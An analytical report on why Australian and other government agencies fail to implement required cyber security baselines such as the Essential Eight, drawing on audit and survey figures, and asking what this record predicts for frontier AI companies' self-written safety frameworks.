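# Why required security baselines go unimplemented, and what that predicts for AI safety commitments

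## What a security baseline is, and the steps between a rule and its implementation

A security baseline is a minimum set of security measures that every organisation covered by a rule must have in place. For more than a decade, governments have ordered their own agencies to meet baselines, and auditors in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States keep finding that most fall short. The implementation gap is the difference between what a rule or promise requires and what is in place. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have made safety promises broadly similar in form to these baselines. Whether the agencies' record helps predict how those companies will behave depends on why the agencies fell short.

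Official definitions of a baseline vary a little. In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *control baseline* as "predefined sets of controls" for the needs of a group, and treats it as a starting point that an organisation then tailors to itself. A control is a single security measure. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, instead calls its Essential Eight a minimum and tells organisations to add to it where their circumstances warrant. Most federal departments and agencies must adopt these eight measures.

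### One measure: multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a person logging in to give two or more proofs of identity. A password is something the user knows. MFA adds something the user has, such as a security key or a phone app that generates codes, so that a thief who has guessed or bought the password still cannot get in.

An organisation can claim to "have MFA" in three very different situations: it has a written policy that staff will use MFA, it has installed MFA on some systems, or it has MFA working at every login that needs it.

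A British case shows the difference between the last two. In August 2022, hackers used a customer account without MFA to enter systems belonging to Advanced, which supplies software to the National Health Service, according to *Advanced Computer Software Group Limited* (2025) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. For 890 people receiving care at home, the stolen data included instructions for getting into the house. The ICO fined the company £3.07 million for security failings that put the personal information of 79,404 people at risk. *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (ICO, 2025) gives incomplete MFA coverage as an example of those failings.

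Advanced's MFA protected 95% of its records but was missing from one public-facing environment, according to *ICO ransomware fine cut from £6m to £3.07m for NHS SaaS provider*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May. SC Media UK quoted the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, as saying that "the lack of complete coverage meant hackers could gain access". The 95% is a share of records, but attackers look for a login that lacks the second factor, so the last few per cent of coverage can matter more than all the rest.

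### Maturity levels

Governments use maturity levels to rate how fully an organisation has implemented a set of security measures. Australia and the United States both use the term, but their scales measure different things.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) matches each level above Zero to a kind of attacker. Level One addresses attackers who use widely available tools on whatever victims they find. Level Two addresses attackers who will spend more time on a target and trick staff into handing over their credentials (phishing). Level Three addresses attackers who adapt to the particular organisation, for instance by stealing the token that a system issues after a successful login.

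The American scale tracks how deeply a practice has taken root in an agency. CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), a scoring manual on the site of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has five levels: ad hoc, defined, consistently implemented, managed and measurable, and optimised. The White House budget office regards Level 4 as effective security, although inspectors may judge a lower-scoring agency effective in the light of its risks. Applied to MFA, the two scales look like this:

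| Level | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The organisation does not meet Level 1 | No such level |
| 1 | MFA for staff and customers on online services that hold sensitive data | The agency has no plan for strong authentication |
| 2 | Also for all users of the organisation's systems, by methods that resist phishing | The agency has a plan and has assessed the risks |
| 3 | Also for data repositories; customers too must use methods that resist phishing | The agency has installed it consistently, in line with federal targets |
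| 4 | No such level | All users log in this way to the systems concerned |
| 5 | No such level | A single sign-on system covers the whole agency |

An American agency at Level 2 may have nothing but a plan. An Australian one at Level 2 has MFA running across its systems.

The two governments also combine scores differently. An Australian agency's overall level is the level of its weakest measure (Australian Signals Directorate, *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025*, 2025), whereas American inspectors start from averages and then apply judgement. An organisation at Level 3 on seven measures and Level 0 on the eighth would average about 2.6, but its Australian rating would be zero. The Australian rule fits the Advanced case better, because an attacker needs only one weak point, but it also makes failure rates look worse than an average would.

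The requirements for a level also change. Before November 2023, the Essential Eight did not specify which proofs of identity counted as MFA, and some agencies adopted weaker forms that used security questions or biometrics. The Australian Signals Directorate then tightened the requirement. Chris Horlyck, a Directorate official, confirmed in iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* that such changes can make an organisation seem to go backwards when its security has not worsened. The Directorate is now consulting on a successor to the Essential Eight (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

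### Who assesses, and on what evidence

A self-assessment is an organisation's own report of whether it meets a requirement. An outside assessment is the same check done by someone the organisation does not control. Australia relies heavily on self-assessment. Agencies fill in an annual survey, and the Australian Signals Directorate supplements their answers with quarterly scans of internet-facing systems. The Directorate's maturity model has no general requirement for independent certification, though a government directive, a regulator or a contract may impose one. American law requires an independent evaluation of each federal agency every year, by the agency's inspector general (a watchdog with its own legal standing) or an external auditor.

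The quality of the evidence matters as much as the identity of the assessor. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* (2022) sorts evidence into four grades. A written policy or verbal assurance is "poor", a screenshot or copied report of a system's settings is "fair", and inspecting the settings directly on the system is "good". Only a live test is "excellent", which for MFA means trying to log in to check that the system requires a second factor. By this measure, an in-house team that attacks its own login pages gathers better evidence than an outside auditor who reads policies and interviews managers.

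Outside assessors are still more likely to look beyond what they are shown. According to the guide, organisations might show an assessor only their main login portal, so assessors should search for others that are open to the internet. But the assessor and system owner agree on the scope and the number of machines to sample, and a narrow scope can cause an outside assessment to miss the same things as a self-assessment.

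### Compensating controls and legacy systems

Rules of this kind allow compensating controls, which are measures an organisation uses in place of required ones and which should protect equally well. NIST's definition of *compensating controls* requires "equivalent or comparable protection", which is slightly looser than the Australian requirement of equivalence.

The Australian Signals Directorate gives two worked examples. In one, an organisation cannot patch a low-risk server, so it plans to retire it within two months, names a risk owner, and adds strong substitute protections. An assessor lets the organisation keep its rating. In the other, an organisation leaves MFA switched off on a cloud service because turning it on seems more trouble than it is worth and users would complain. It simply accepts the risk, and the assessor fails it. According to Slaughter and May's note, Advanced also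 raised its customers' reluctance about MFA.

Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model FAQ* (2021), an organisation that skips MFA altogether and offers only its acceptance of the risk or an insurance policy drops to Level Zero overall. Someone with authority should review approved exceptions within a year. These rules depend on a judgement of equivalence, and in a self-assessment the organisation that wants the exception also makes that judgement.

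These provisions are hardest to apply to legacy systems, which are old technologies that their makers no longer fully support and on which required measures may be impossible to implement. The Australian Signals Directorate does not exempt such systems and urges organisations to upgrade them as a priority, using compensating controls in the meantime. But the Essential Eight also tells organisations to replace operating systems that their makers no longer support. An agency that runs one is therefore in breach from the start, and changing settings will not fix that. It has to buy and build a replacement, which can take years.

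### Seven steps from rule to effect

A baseline protects nobody until a whole sequence of people have acted on it. The sequence has seven steps:

1. **A government adopts the rule.** The wording has to be definite enough for people to tell compliance from its absence. "Strong authentication" invites argument in a way that "phishing-resistant MFA for all users" does not.
2. **Someone becomes responsible.** On the American scale an agency reaches Level 2 for this when it has told its leaders that they answer for cyber security risk, and Level 3 when the duties appear in job descriptions and performance plans.
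3. **Money and staff follow.** CISA lists adequate resources only at Level 4 of the same measure. An agency can thus score respectably for its allocation of duties while the people who hold them lack the means to carry them out.
4. **Staff install the measure everywhere.** Advanced fell short here, with one environment left over.
5. **Staff maintain it.** New accounts appear, and so do new flaws. Under the Essential Eight an organisation has 48 hours to fix a critical flaw in an online service, every time one emerges. Slaughter and May's note also reports that there was no evidence that Advanced had patched a well-publicised flaw, ZeroLogon, on the affected server.
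6. **Someone checks.** The check may be a self-assessment or an outside one, and the evidence may be anything from a policy document to a live test.
7. **Failure has a consequence.** Advanced paid a fine, though only after the attack. Inside American agencies, leaders who hold staff to account and enforce the requirements are a mark of Level 5, the top of the scale.

Each case in the following sections needs to be traced to the step that failed, which is not always the step where the failure was discovered. A portal may lack MFA because nobody budgeted for installing it, or because managers knew nobody would check. An auditor who records the missing measure has not necessarily explained why it is missing, and a government that misreads the cause will pick the wrong remedy. A stricter deadline, for example, does little for an agency that cannot afford to replace its old systems.

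### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. The idea gained wide formal backing in May 2024, when sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, voluntarily pledged at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the pledge. Each organisation promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, to assess whether a model had crossed them, and to explain which safeguards would bring the risk back down. If no safeguard could do so, it would not develop or deploy the model.

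Like a baseline, a framework is a promised set of measures. A level of risk triggers them, much as an Australian organisation picks its maturity level by the attackers it expects. The Seoul text covers most of the seven steps, but it is weaker on the last ones. Signatories commit to assigning roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources", and to monitoring whether their safeguards remain adequate. However, they need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their adherence, and the text contains no penalty for a company that fails.

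The main difference is that the company writes the framework itself. The Australian Signals Directorate can raise a maturity level and so open a gap at agencies that have changed nothing. A developer can close a gap by rewriting its promise, which the Seoul text permits as long as the company publishes its reasons. The company also influences when its safeguards are required. An agency must use MFA whether or not it feels threatened, but many of a framework's safeguards are required only once the developer's own tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that tests weakly, or reads its results generously, may never have to apply them. Compliance is also harder to check. An assessor can test MFA in a minute by trying to log in, but nobody has such a simple test for whether safeguards keep a severe risk below a threshold, and the signatories themselves refer to the "evolving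 state of the science".

### When one record can forecast another

Past performance is good evidence about a new case when the same causes are at work in both. A motor insurer can use last year's accidents to price next year's policies because the roads and drivers will be much the same, but it shouldn't use them to price ship insurance. Similarly, knowing that agencies miss their baselines does little to help us predict what AI companies will do unless we also know why agencies miss them. Failures caused by legacy systems would have little bearing on a young company with new equipment. But if agencies fail because they grade themselves and face no consequences for a poor grade, their record is highly relevant to a company that writes, tests and grades its own framework.

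Comparing agencies with AI companies also requires counting failures the same way. An agency that misses one of eight measures fails the Australian standard, while a company that breaks one promise among dozens might look nearly perfect under a more lenient rule. The groups also differ in size, with 102 Australian government bodies subject to the Essential Eight requirement and sixteen signatories in Seoul. A high failure rate among the Australian bodies could support a forecast that most developers will leave some promise unfinished, but it would be much weaker evidence of which promise that will be or whether harm will follow.

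To judge how far the causes match, we have to look at individual cases, including ones where organisations met the requirements. A baseline that agencies reached on time would be evidence against a pessimistic forecast, as would a safety promise that a developer kept even though it was expensive.

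## Australia's Essential Eight: thirteen years of missed requirements

In April 2013 the Australian government ordered its departments and agencies to adopt four security measures that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) had put at the top of its advice. Agencies had to allow only approved programs to run on their computers, install security fixes (patches) for their applications, do the same for their operating systems, and limit who holds administrator privileges, which let a user change almost anything on a system. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which reports to Parliament on federal bodies, considers that these "Top Four" could mitigate most cyber security incidents.

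The order is part of the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's security rules for its own organisations. It binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities, the departments and agencies that are legally part of the government. Corporate entities and government-owned companies have their own legal identity, and ASD only recommends the measures to them. The most widely quoted compliance figures combine the two groups.

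### Nine years of the Top Four

ANAO published five audits on the subject between 2013–14 and 2019–20. Six of the 17 organisations it examined had fully implemented the Top Four, and it judged only those six cyber resilient, meaning able to detect an attack, keep operating and recover. The 17 include some bodies outside the mandate, because one audit covered government businesses and corporate entities. For non-corporate entities alone, ANAO put the compliance rate in its audits since 2014 at 24 per cent.

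The next audit, *Cyber Security Strategies of Non-Corporate Commonwealth Entities* (2020–21), had worse findings. None of the seven agencies ANAO examined had all four measures fully in place. The seven included the Attorney-General's Department, which administered the framework at the time, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Six of the seven had reported that they had not fully implemented the Top Four, and three of those six had set no date for reaching the required level, although the order was by then about seven years old.

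These samples are small and were not random. ANAO picked the seven agencies to cover the range from high to low self-ratings. But every agency bound by the order also files an annual return on its own compliance, and these returns show similar results. In 2018–19, 28 per cent of non-corporate entities reported full implementation. A later ANAO audit gives the same share for 2020–21, and ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2023* (2023) gives 25 per cent for 2021–22. Between 2014–15 and 2017–18, agencies reported missing this requirement more often than any other mandatory one in the framework.

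Most agencies reported a gap between the requirements and their own practice every year, and some of them understated it. The government therefore did not need auditors to learn that the gap existed.

### Eight measures at Level 2

In February 2017, ASD expanded its list to eight measures, which it recommended as a baseline. It added MFA, regular backups, limits on Microsoft Office macros (small programs inside documents, which attackers use to deliver malicious code) and "user application hardening", which means switching off risky features in browsers and similar software. The four additions remained optional for agencies until 1 July 2022, when the framework began to require all eight at Maturity Level 2.

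Twice as many measures were now compulsory, but ASD had also rebuilt the maturity scale, so it is hard to say how much stricter the requirement was. The first maturity model, in June 2017, had five levels. By October 2020 there were three, running from "partly" to "fully" aligned with the intent of a measure, and agencies had to reach the top level for each of the Top Four. ASD then brought back a Level Zero, as iTnews reported in *ACSC reinstates level zero maturity rating in Essential Eight*, and the present levels correspond to kinds of attacker. An agency that went from Level Three in 2020 to Level Two in 2022 had not necessarily become less secure, because the two ratings used different scales.

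ASD surveys federal bodies every year. In 2022, just before the wider mandate took effect, 19 per cent of respondents had all eight measures at Level 2. The share was 25 per cent in 2023, 15 per cent in 2024 and 22 per cent in 2025.

These figures include credit for compensating controls. ASD found that without that credit, the share would have been 17 per cent in 2023 and 11 per cent in 2022. About a third of the bodies that passed in 2023 therefore did so only because a substitute was judged to be as good as the measure it replaced.

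The figures also include many bodies that the requirement does not bind. Of the 180 that answered in 2025, the mandate binds 101, which is every non-corporate entity still operating. The other 79 are corporate entities and companies, which ASD encourages to take part. ASD does not publish separate results for the two groups. Even if all of the roughly 40 bodies that complied (22 per cent of 180) came from the bound group, only about 40 per cent of that group would have complied three years after the deadline. The true rate could be much lower.

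ASD has promised the 2026 edition of its survey report by the end of the year, but it had not appeared by early December. The web edition may come later still, because ASD did not publish the web edition of the November 2025 report until 12 February (ASD, 2026).

### What the weakest-measure rule does to the score

ASD's annual report and the previous one, *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024), give the percentage of responding bodies that reached Level 2 or higher on each measure. The first four rows are the original Top Four.

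| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application control (approved programs only) | 52 | 57 | 36 | 48 |
| Patching applications | 42 | 44 | 45 | 56 |
| Patching operating systems | 47 | 46 | 51 | 62 |
| Restricting administrator privileges | 35 | 40 | 31 | 46 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 44 | 54 | 23 | 34 |
| Restricting Office macros | 44 | 64 | 68 | 81 |
| User application hardening | 34 | 48 | 37 | 49 |
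| Regular backups | 55 | 70 | 59 | 67 |
| **All eight measures** | **19** | **25** | **15** | **22** |

A body's overall level is that of its weakest measure, so it counts in the last row only if it also counts in all the others. In 2025 only 34 per cent had MFA at Level 2, so the overall share could not exceed 34 per cent, whatever the results for macros or backups. It could have been as low as zero, because the individual shares are small enough that every body could have missed Level 2 on at least one measure.

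Suppose that a body's success on one measure had no bearing on its chances with the next. The overall share would then be the product of the eight individual ones:

0.48 × 0.56 × 0.62 × 0.46 × 0.34 × 0.81 × 0.49 × 0.67 ≈ 0.007

That is 0.7 per cent, or about one body out of 180. The actual figure was 22 per cent, or about 40 bodies, which is roughly thirty times as many. Success is heavily concentrated in the same organisations. Roughly two in three of the bodies that had MFA at Level 2 had everything else as well.

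The same table gives a rough idea of how far behind the other bodies are. The eight shares for 2025 add up to 4.43, which is the average number of measures that a body had at Level 2. The 22 per cent of bodies with all eight account for 1.76 of that (0.22 × 8). The remaining 2.67 is spread over the other 78 per cent, or about 3.4 measures each. The weakest-measure rule is harsh, but the bodies that failed it were missing more than half the measures on average, so they were not mostly one setting away from a pass.

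It is harder to establish why success clusters, because ASD does not say which bodies passed. The clustering suggests that an organisation's management, its budget, the age of its systems or whether it buys its IT from a competent provider matters more than technical difficulties with individual measures, which would scatter failures more evenly. Self-reporting may also explain the pattern, since a body that marks itself generously on one measure may well do so on all eight.

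### The reasons agencies give

Agencies most often cite old technology as the obstacle. In 2025, 59 per cent of respondents told ASD that legacy systems had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, compared with 71 per cent in 2024 and 52 per cent in 2023. Old systems can also let intruders into newer ones on the same network, so an agency can't safely ignore them.

Legacy systems do not explain all of the shortfall, though. In 2025, 78 per cent of bodies fell short of Level 2, and at least 19 per cent of respondents did so without complaining of old technology.

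ASD also asks why bodies keep these systems. In 2024 the most common main reason was that replacing them was not a priority (25 per cent), followed by a lack of dedicated funding (24 per cent), the lack of a viable replacement (16 per cent), the time needed to retire a system (16 per cent) and a shortage of skilled staff (8 per cent). By 2025 funding and the lack of a replacement were the top two reasons, together making up 64 per cent of answers, and low priority had dropped well down the list. The systems themselves are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. ASD reported fewer categories in 2025, which may explain part of the shift. The answers also overlap, because an agency that decides not to pay for a new system could truthfully cite either low priority or a lack of funding, and a lack of funding reflects better on the agency.

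In 2025, about three-quarters of respondents had funded work to improve their security, more than three times the share at Level 2. Overall, 91 per cent had planned such work, and 83 per cent of those had funded it. ASD does not publish the amounts, so the funding may have been enough for new software and training but not for replacing a payments system from the 1990s. Its effects may also take years to appear in the scores.

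Most bodies have plans for cyber attacks. In 2025, 82 per cent had a cyber security strategy, 90 per cent had a plan for responding to an incident, and 92 per cent had covered cyber attacks in their plans for keeping services running. These figures are better compared with the 55 per cent average for a single measure than with the 22 per cent, which combines all eight. On that basis the gap between planning and implementation is about 30 percentage points instead of 60 or more.

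The gap is still large, and the planning figures show a similar one. In 2023, 82 per cent of bodies had an incident plan, but only 69 per cent of those, or about 57 per cent of all respondents, practised it at least every two years. In 2025, 87 per cent gave their staff yearly cyber security training, but only 45 per cent gave yearly training to the people with administrator privileges, whose mistakes can do the most damage. A small team can write a strategy and update it occasionally, but application control has to work on every machine, and someone has to keep adjusting it as staff ask for new programs.

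Outside contractors run many of those machines. In the 2018–19 returns, agencies that had missed the requirement said one of their main difficulties was their limited influence over whether suppliers implemented the measures. ANAO followed this up at the Australian Federal Police, the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade and the Australian Taxation Office. All three had contracts that obliged the supplier to follow the government's security rules, but none had set out what would happen if it didn't. The contracts' financial penalties for poor performance did not cover cyber security.

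Results differed among the three agencies. Hitachi had processes for patching operating systems and applications, but the police had none for the applications on the servers that Hitachi managed. Telstra had not patched the operating systems of the foreign ministry's network devices as the rules required, though the ministry replied that this contract was unusual and did not reflect its wider security. The tax office audited its supplier, DXC, on the Top Four every quarter, and ANAO found that DXC had implemented operating system patching and application control. These cases show that an agency can outsource IT without losing control of it, and that a contract clause achieves little if the customer never checks compliance. Three agencies are too few to prove that the quarterly audits caused the tax office's better result.

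Another cause is that very little happens to agencies if they fail, though they are less likely to volunteer this one. In its 2020–21 audit, ANAO concluded that the arrangements for ministers to hold agencies to account were not strong enough to drive improvement, and recommended that the government strengthen them. The three bodies responsible for cyber security policy and operations (ASD, the Attorney-General's Department and the Department of Home Affairs) "noted" this recommendation, which committed them to nothing. They had agreed, at least in principle, to every other recommendation addressed to them.

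Public embarrassment also puts little pressure on agencies, because ASD's annual reports to Parliament do not name them. ASD reasonably worries that a list of weak agencies would help attackers choose targets. As a result, voters and most members of Parliament can see that roughly four in five bodies fall short but cannot find out which ones. ANAO thought that accountability inside government has to be stronger where public accountability is missing, but it did not find that it was.

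Most of this evidence points to failures in the later stages of implementation. Agencies had responsibilities and plans, and many had budgets, but they failed to install the measures everywhere and keep them working. They faced few consequences for falling short.

### When the standard rises

Most of the drop from 25 to 15 per cent in 2024 was probably due to a change in the test rather than worse security. ASD (2023) said it updates the maturity model annually, based on threat intelligence, penetration tests and real incidents, and the November 2023 update was large.

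The effect is clearest for MFA, because the update ruled out the security questions that some agencies relied on. An agency that used a password and a security question could pass in October 2023 and fail in December without changing its login process. The share of bodies at Level 2 for MFA fell from 54 to 23 per cent.

ASD made smaller changes elsewhere. For application control, it moved the requirement to block programs on a Microsoft-recommended blocklist from Level 3 to Level 2 and added a yearly review of the rules. The share fell from 57 to 36 per cent. For backups, it told organisations to set priorities by how critical data was to their business; many had previously backed up only what they considered "important". That share fell from 70 to 59 per cent.

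ASD wrote in its 2024 report that the new requirements "may account for" the decline, and a year later it called them the primary reason. Results from other years give some support to the later view. A smaller update in November 2022 affected only the two patching measures, requiring organisations to search their networks automatically for devices at least every fortnight and to keep their vulnerability scanners' databases current. Over the following survey year, operating system patching fell by one point and application patching rose by two, while the other six measures rose by between 5 and 20 points. ASD did not change the model in 2024–25, and all eight measures improved.

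The 2023 update also revised the deadlines for patching, yet both patching measures rose in 2024. This suggests that a stricter requirement lowers the score when many organisations were relying on something that no longer counts, but not in every case. A change in who answered the survey is a weaker explanation for lower scores. Participation rose from 87 to 94 per cent in 2024, but ASD found that the extra respondents had no substantial impact on the overall findings.

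None of this establishes that agencies were as secure in 2024 as in 2023, since nobody rescored the earlier answers under the later rules. In one sense, an agency that changed nothing did become less secure, because ASD tightened the model after attackers found ways around the older defences. On this reading, the 25 per cent in 2023 overstated agencies' security more than the 15 per cent in 2024 understated it.

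The weakest-measure rule then amplified the change. Adding up the table's columns gives an average of 4.2 measures at Level 2 per body in 2023, 3.5 in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025. By that count, agencies had more than recovered by 2025, against a tougher standard. The headline share was still three percentage points below its 2023 level, mainly because MFA had recovered to only 34 per cent and the headline share cannot exceed the share for any single measure.

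A rising standard can explain the dip, so four annual figures are weak evidence of a trend. But the rising standard does much less to explain why three-quarters of bodies were failing before the dip. The overall share at Level 2 rose by only seven points in a year when the requirements did not change. At that rate, and if ASD never tightened the model again, all bodies would reach Level 2 in about 2036. Even that may be optimistic, because the last bodies to comply are likely to have the oldest systems.

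ASD has mostly moved the agencies' standard upwards, whereas an AI company that writes its own safety framework can also lower it.

### The replacement announced in 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is replacing the Essential Eight. It opened a consultation on a successor on 15 June 2026 and launched the successor, ASD Essentials, on 15 October.

Chris Horlyck, the ASD official in charge of the change, gave iTnews two main reasons for it. First, ASD designed the Essential Eight for organisations that ran their own computers in their own buildings. Many now rent software and computing power from cloud providers, who handle part of the security, and the old requirements are unclear about who should do what. Second, ASD had been adding its response to each new method of attack to the existing maturity levels, which kept changing the standard. The new series is supposed to separate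 the two, so that ASD can update its advice about threats without changing a fixed set of levels.

The first three chapters cover enterprise IT, cloud services and operational technology, meaning the systems that run physical equipment such as power stations. The enterprise IT chapter directly succeeds the Essential Eight. According to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), each chapter has principles, which describe the outcomes an organisation should achieve, and actions, which describe how to achieve them. The framework applies these to "domains", groups of assets and business functions that carry similar risks. Every domain gets its own maturity rating, and according to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*, organisations will report area by area.

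This should give managers a more useful picture. An agency with strong protection for its tax records and a weak test server would no longer look the same as one with weak protection throughout. But ASD may stop publishing a combined score, the one number that made the problem easy for Parliament to see. Nobody could then tell whether the 2025 figure of 22 per cent had risen or fallen, which would be convenient for the agencies after thirteen years of poor results.

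Rules about outcomes are also harder to check than rules about settings. An assessor can establish in minutes whether an agency blocks macros from the internet, but two competent assessors might disagree over whether it has reduced a risk sufficiently. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, an association of IT professionals that publishes Information Age, said the question under the Essential Eight was whether an organisation had ticked the box, and now it is whether its security works: "that is a better question but someone has to answer it." Australia has a little over 400 government-registered security assessors, who work mainly for governments and large companies. Ralston was worried chiefly about smaller businesses, which have to look elsewhere. Many federal agencies assess themselves, and rules that leave more to judgement make it easier for them to rate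 their own security generously.

After the launch, ASD told organisations to keep meeting their current obligations until regulators announce changes, and it is maintaining both frameworks during the transition. Federal agencies must therefore still reach Level 2 on all eight measures. In June, Horlyck expected ASD to start phasing out the Essential Eight in about a year and to retire it in about two, around the middle of 2028. Agencies still short of Level 2 have to decide how much to spend on reaching a standard that ASD plans to withdraw. Horlyck says the investment will remain relevant under the new series, and he is probably right, since the enterprise IT chapter grew out of the same eight measures. Even so, agencies that want to delay can now cite the planned withdrawal.

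## Australian agencies' own reports compared with outside checks

Almost every Australian figure so far comes from agencies' reports on themselves. Under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the head of each agency approves its annual security report, which goes to the responsible minister and the department in charge of the framework. The Attorney-General's Department was in charge until August 2023, when the Department of Home Affairs took over.

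The format of agencies' self-reports has changed twice. Until 2017–18, agencies declared themselves compliant or non-compliant. From 2018–19, they graded each measure on a four-level scale from "partial" to "excelled". Since 2024–25, they have marked each requirement as fully implemented, risk managed or not yet implemented. "Risk managed" means the agency has other protections in place until it can meet the requirement.

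Reported compliance fell sharply when agencies first used a new reporting form. In 2016–17, 60 per cent of agencies said they complied with the Top Four, according to ANAO, but in 2018–19 only 28 per cent reported full implementation. The government had reworded the requirement in between, but agencies are unlikely to have abandoned that many security measures in two years. They probably found it harder to claim success on each of the four measures than to tick a single box. The lower figure was also much closer to the auditors' results. By mid-2018, ANAO had judged four of the 14 organisations it examined compliant, or 29 per cent. The more detailed questionnaire seems to have removed much of the exaggeration without an audit.

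### Fifteen claims, and how many held

ANAO's 2017–18 audit compared July 2017 reports by the Treasury, the National Archives and Geoscience Australia with the state of their systems in March 2018. Its 2020–21 audit covered nine bodies, but it examined two of them, ASD and Home Affairs, only for their part in running the policy. Three of the other seven had claimed to have fully implemented at least one of the Top Four, and ANAO tested those claims.

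| Audit | Organisation | Measures it claimed to have fully in place | Claims that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Treasury | 3 | 3 |
| 2017–18 | National Archives | 4 | 2 |
| 2017–18 | Geoscience Australia | 0 | – |
| 2020–21 | Prime Minister and Cabinet | 4 | 3 |
| 2020–21 | Attorney-General's Department | 2 | 1 |
| 2020–21 | Future Fund (a state investment fund) | 2 | 2 |
| **Both** | | **15** | **11** |

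Eleven of the 15 claims (73 per cent) were correct, but the rule requires every measure. If each claim had the same 73 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a claim to have all four measures would have a 29 per cent chance of being right ((11/15)⁴), and a claim to have all eight would have an 8 per cent chance. Errors probably cluster in the same agencies, which would make these figures too low. Still, two organisations claimed to have all four measures, and both were wrong.

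Some of the errors were more serious than others. The National Archives restricted which programs could run on its desktops but not on its servers. It installed fewer than a fifth of critical operating system patches on its servers within the required 48 hours, and some servers ran systems that their makers no longer supported. The Attorney-General's Department had a smaller problem. It patched some servers late because its business units had not agreed when to take them offline.

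ANAO also found that the department had given itself the wrong overall rating. The department had reported the level the framework required, although by its own account two of its four measures fell short. This looks more like confusion than deceit, since the department was running the framework at the time. It also disagreed with ASD about how the framework's levels corresponded to those of the Essential Eight.

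Several organisations reported accurately. The Treasury admitted that it had not finished restricting which programs could run on its servers, and completed the work in February 2018, during the audit. Both of the Future Fund's claims were accurate. Geoscience Australia said it did not comply, and ANAO found that it met none of the four requirements.

An agency could report accurately without keeping good records. Neither the Treasury nor the National Archives could show ANAO the evidence behind its return, so a minister reading both could not tell which one to believe. Honest reporting did not lead to prompt repairs either. ASD had told Geoscience Australia in July 2016 that it was failing, but the agency's chief executive accepted the risk, and it planned no further work on the problem until 2017.

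The two audits show that self-assessments can be badly wrong, but six organisations are too few to give a reliable error rate for all agencies. The 2020–21 audit also tested only claims of success, so it could not detect agencies that had underrated themselves.

### Years of calls for verification

In 2018, the Australian National Audit Office judged that the framework was "not driving sufficient improvements in cyber security" because self-assessment was its only compliance mechanism, agencies' returns were not public, and the Australian Signals Directorate did not use them to decide where to follow up. In its 2020–21 audit, the office drew the same conclusion from its five earlier audits.

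ANAO's main recommendation in 2018 was a programme to verify what agencies reported. The Attorney-General's Department agreed "in principle" but said that verification was a matter for ASD. ASD also agreed, but noted that it was not a regulator. In December 2020 the department told its audit committee that it had carried out the recommendation by introducing the new self-assessment form. ASD had also reported carrying it out, citing its annual survey and a programme that helped agencies improve. ANAO found that nobody was verifying what agencies reported. The department sent many returns back, making 78 requests for more information in 2018–19, but it was checking whether agencies had explained their ratings, not whether the ratings were true.

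Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit also wanted more than self-assessment. In 2017 it said every agency bound by the Top Four should comply by June 2018, and asked ANAO to consider auditing the self-assessment system itself. In December 2020 it called the existing accountability mechanisms "limited", as reported in iTnews' *Govt agencies face annual cyber security audits for next five years*. It recommended that ANAO review agencies' cyber resilience every year, in less depth than a full audit. ANAO replied that it would consider this when planning its work.

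The government has since added some checking. ASD's specialists assessed seven high-priority agencies in person in 2024–25. Home Affairs advertised for a contractor to help build an "assurance capability" behind the annual returns, according to SEN News' *Department of Home Affairs Seeks PSPF Assurance Capability Support*. Home Affairs' announcement of its *PSPF Assessment Report 2024–25* describes the newest form as emphasising "evidence-based" compliance. However, ANAO found in its 2026 audit of the Department of Parliamentary Services that agencies still do not have to submit any evidence. Home Affairs may ask for more information to check a return, but by March 2026 it had not asked the Department of Parliamentary Services for any.

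### How 92 per cent and 22 per cent can both be true

In February 2026 the government published two sets of results for the same financial year. According to GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* (2026), the Home Affairs report rated 92 per cent of agencies "effective" overall and 79 per cent effective on technology security. In the web edition of ASD's survey report, 22 per cent of bodies had all eight measures at Level 2.

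The two reports cover different organisations. Home Affairs' report covered 100 departments and agencies, all bound by the framework, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*. ASD's survey also included corporate entities and companies, which the mandate does not bind.

They also measure different things. The overall Home Affairs rating covers six areas, including staff vetting and the physical security of buildings, so an agency with good building security can do well overall despite weak passwords. The technology rating is narrower but still covers more than the Essential Eight. Neither rating follows ASD's weakest-measure rule.

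ANAO's 2026 audit, *Management of cyber security*, reports that on the Essential Eight requirements alone, 47 per cent of agencies told Home Affairs they had fully implemented everything and another 42 per cent said they were managing the risk, a total of 89 per cent. ASD's survey implies that at most about 40 per cent of the agencies bound by the mandate were at Level 2. Even on the assumption most favourable to the agencies, a gap of about 50 percentage points remains, so differences in which agencies were covered cannot explain it.

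Most of those 50 points probably come from how the two systems treat substitutes. ASD requires substitutes to provide equivalent protection, while Home Affairs asks only for "proportional mitigations" and does not penalise agencies for relying on them. An agency could therefore mark all eight measures as risk managed without lowering its Home Affairs score.

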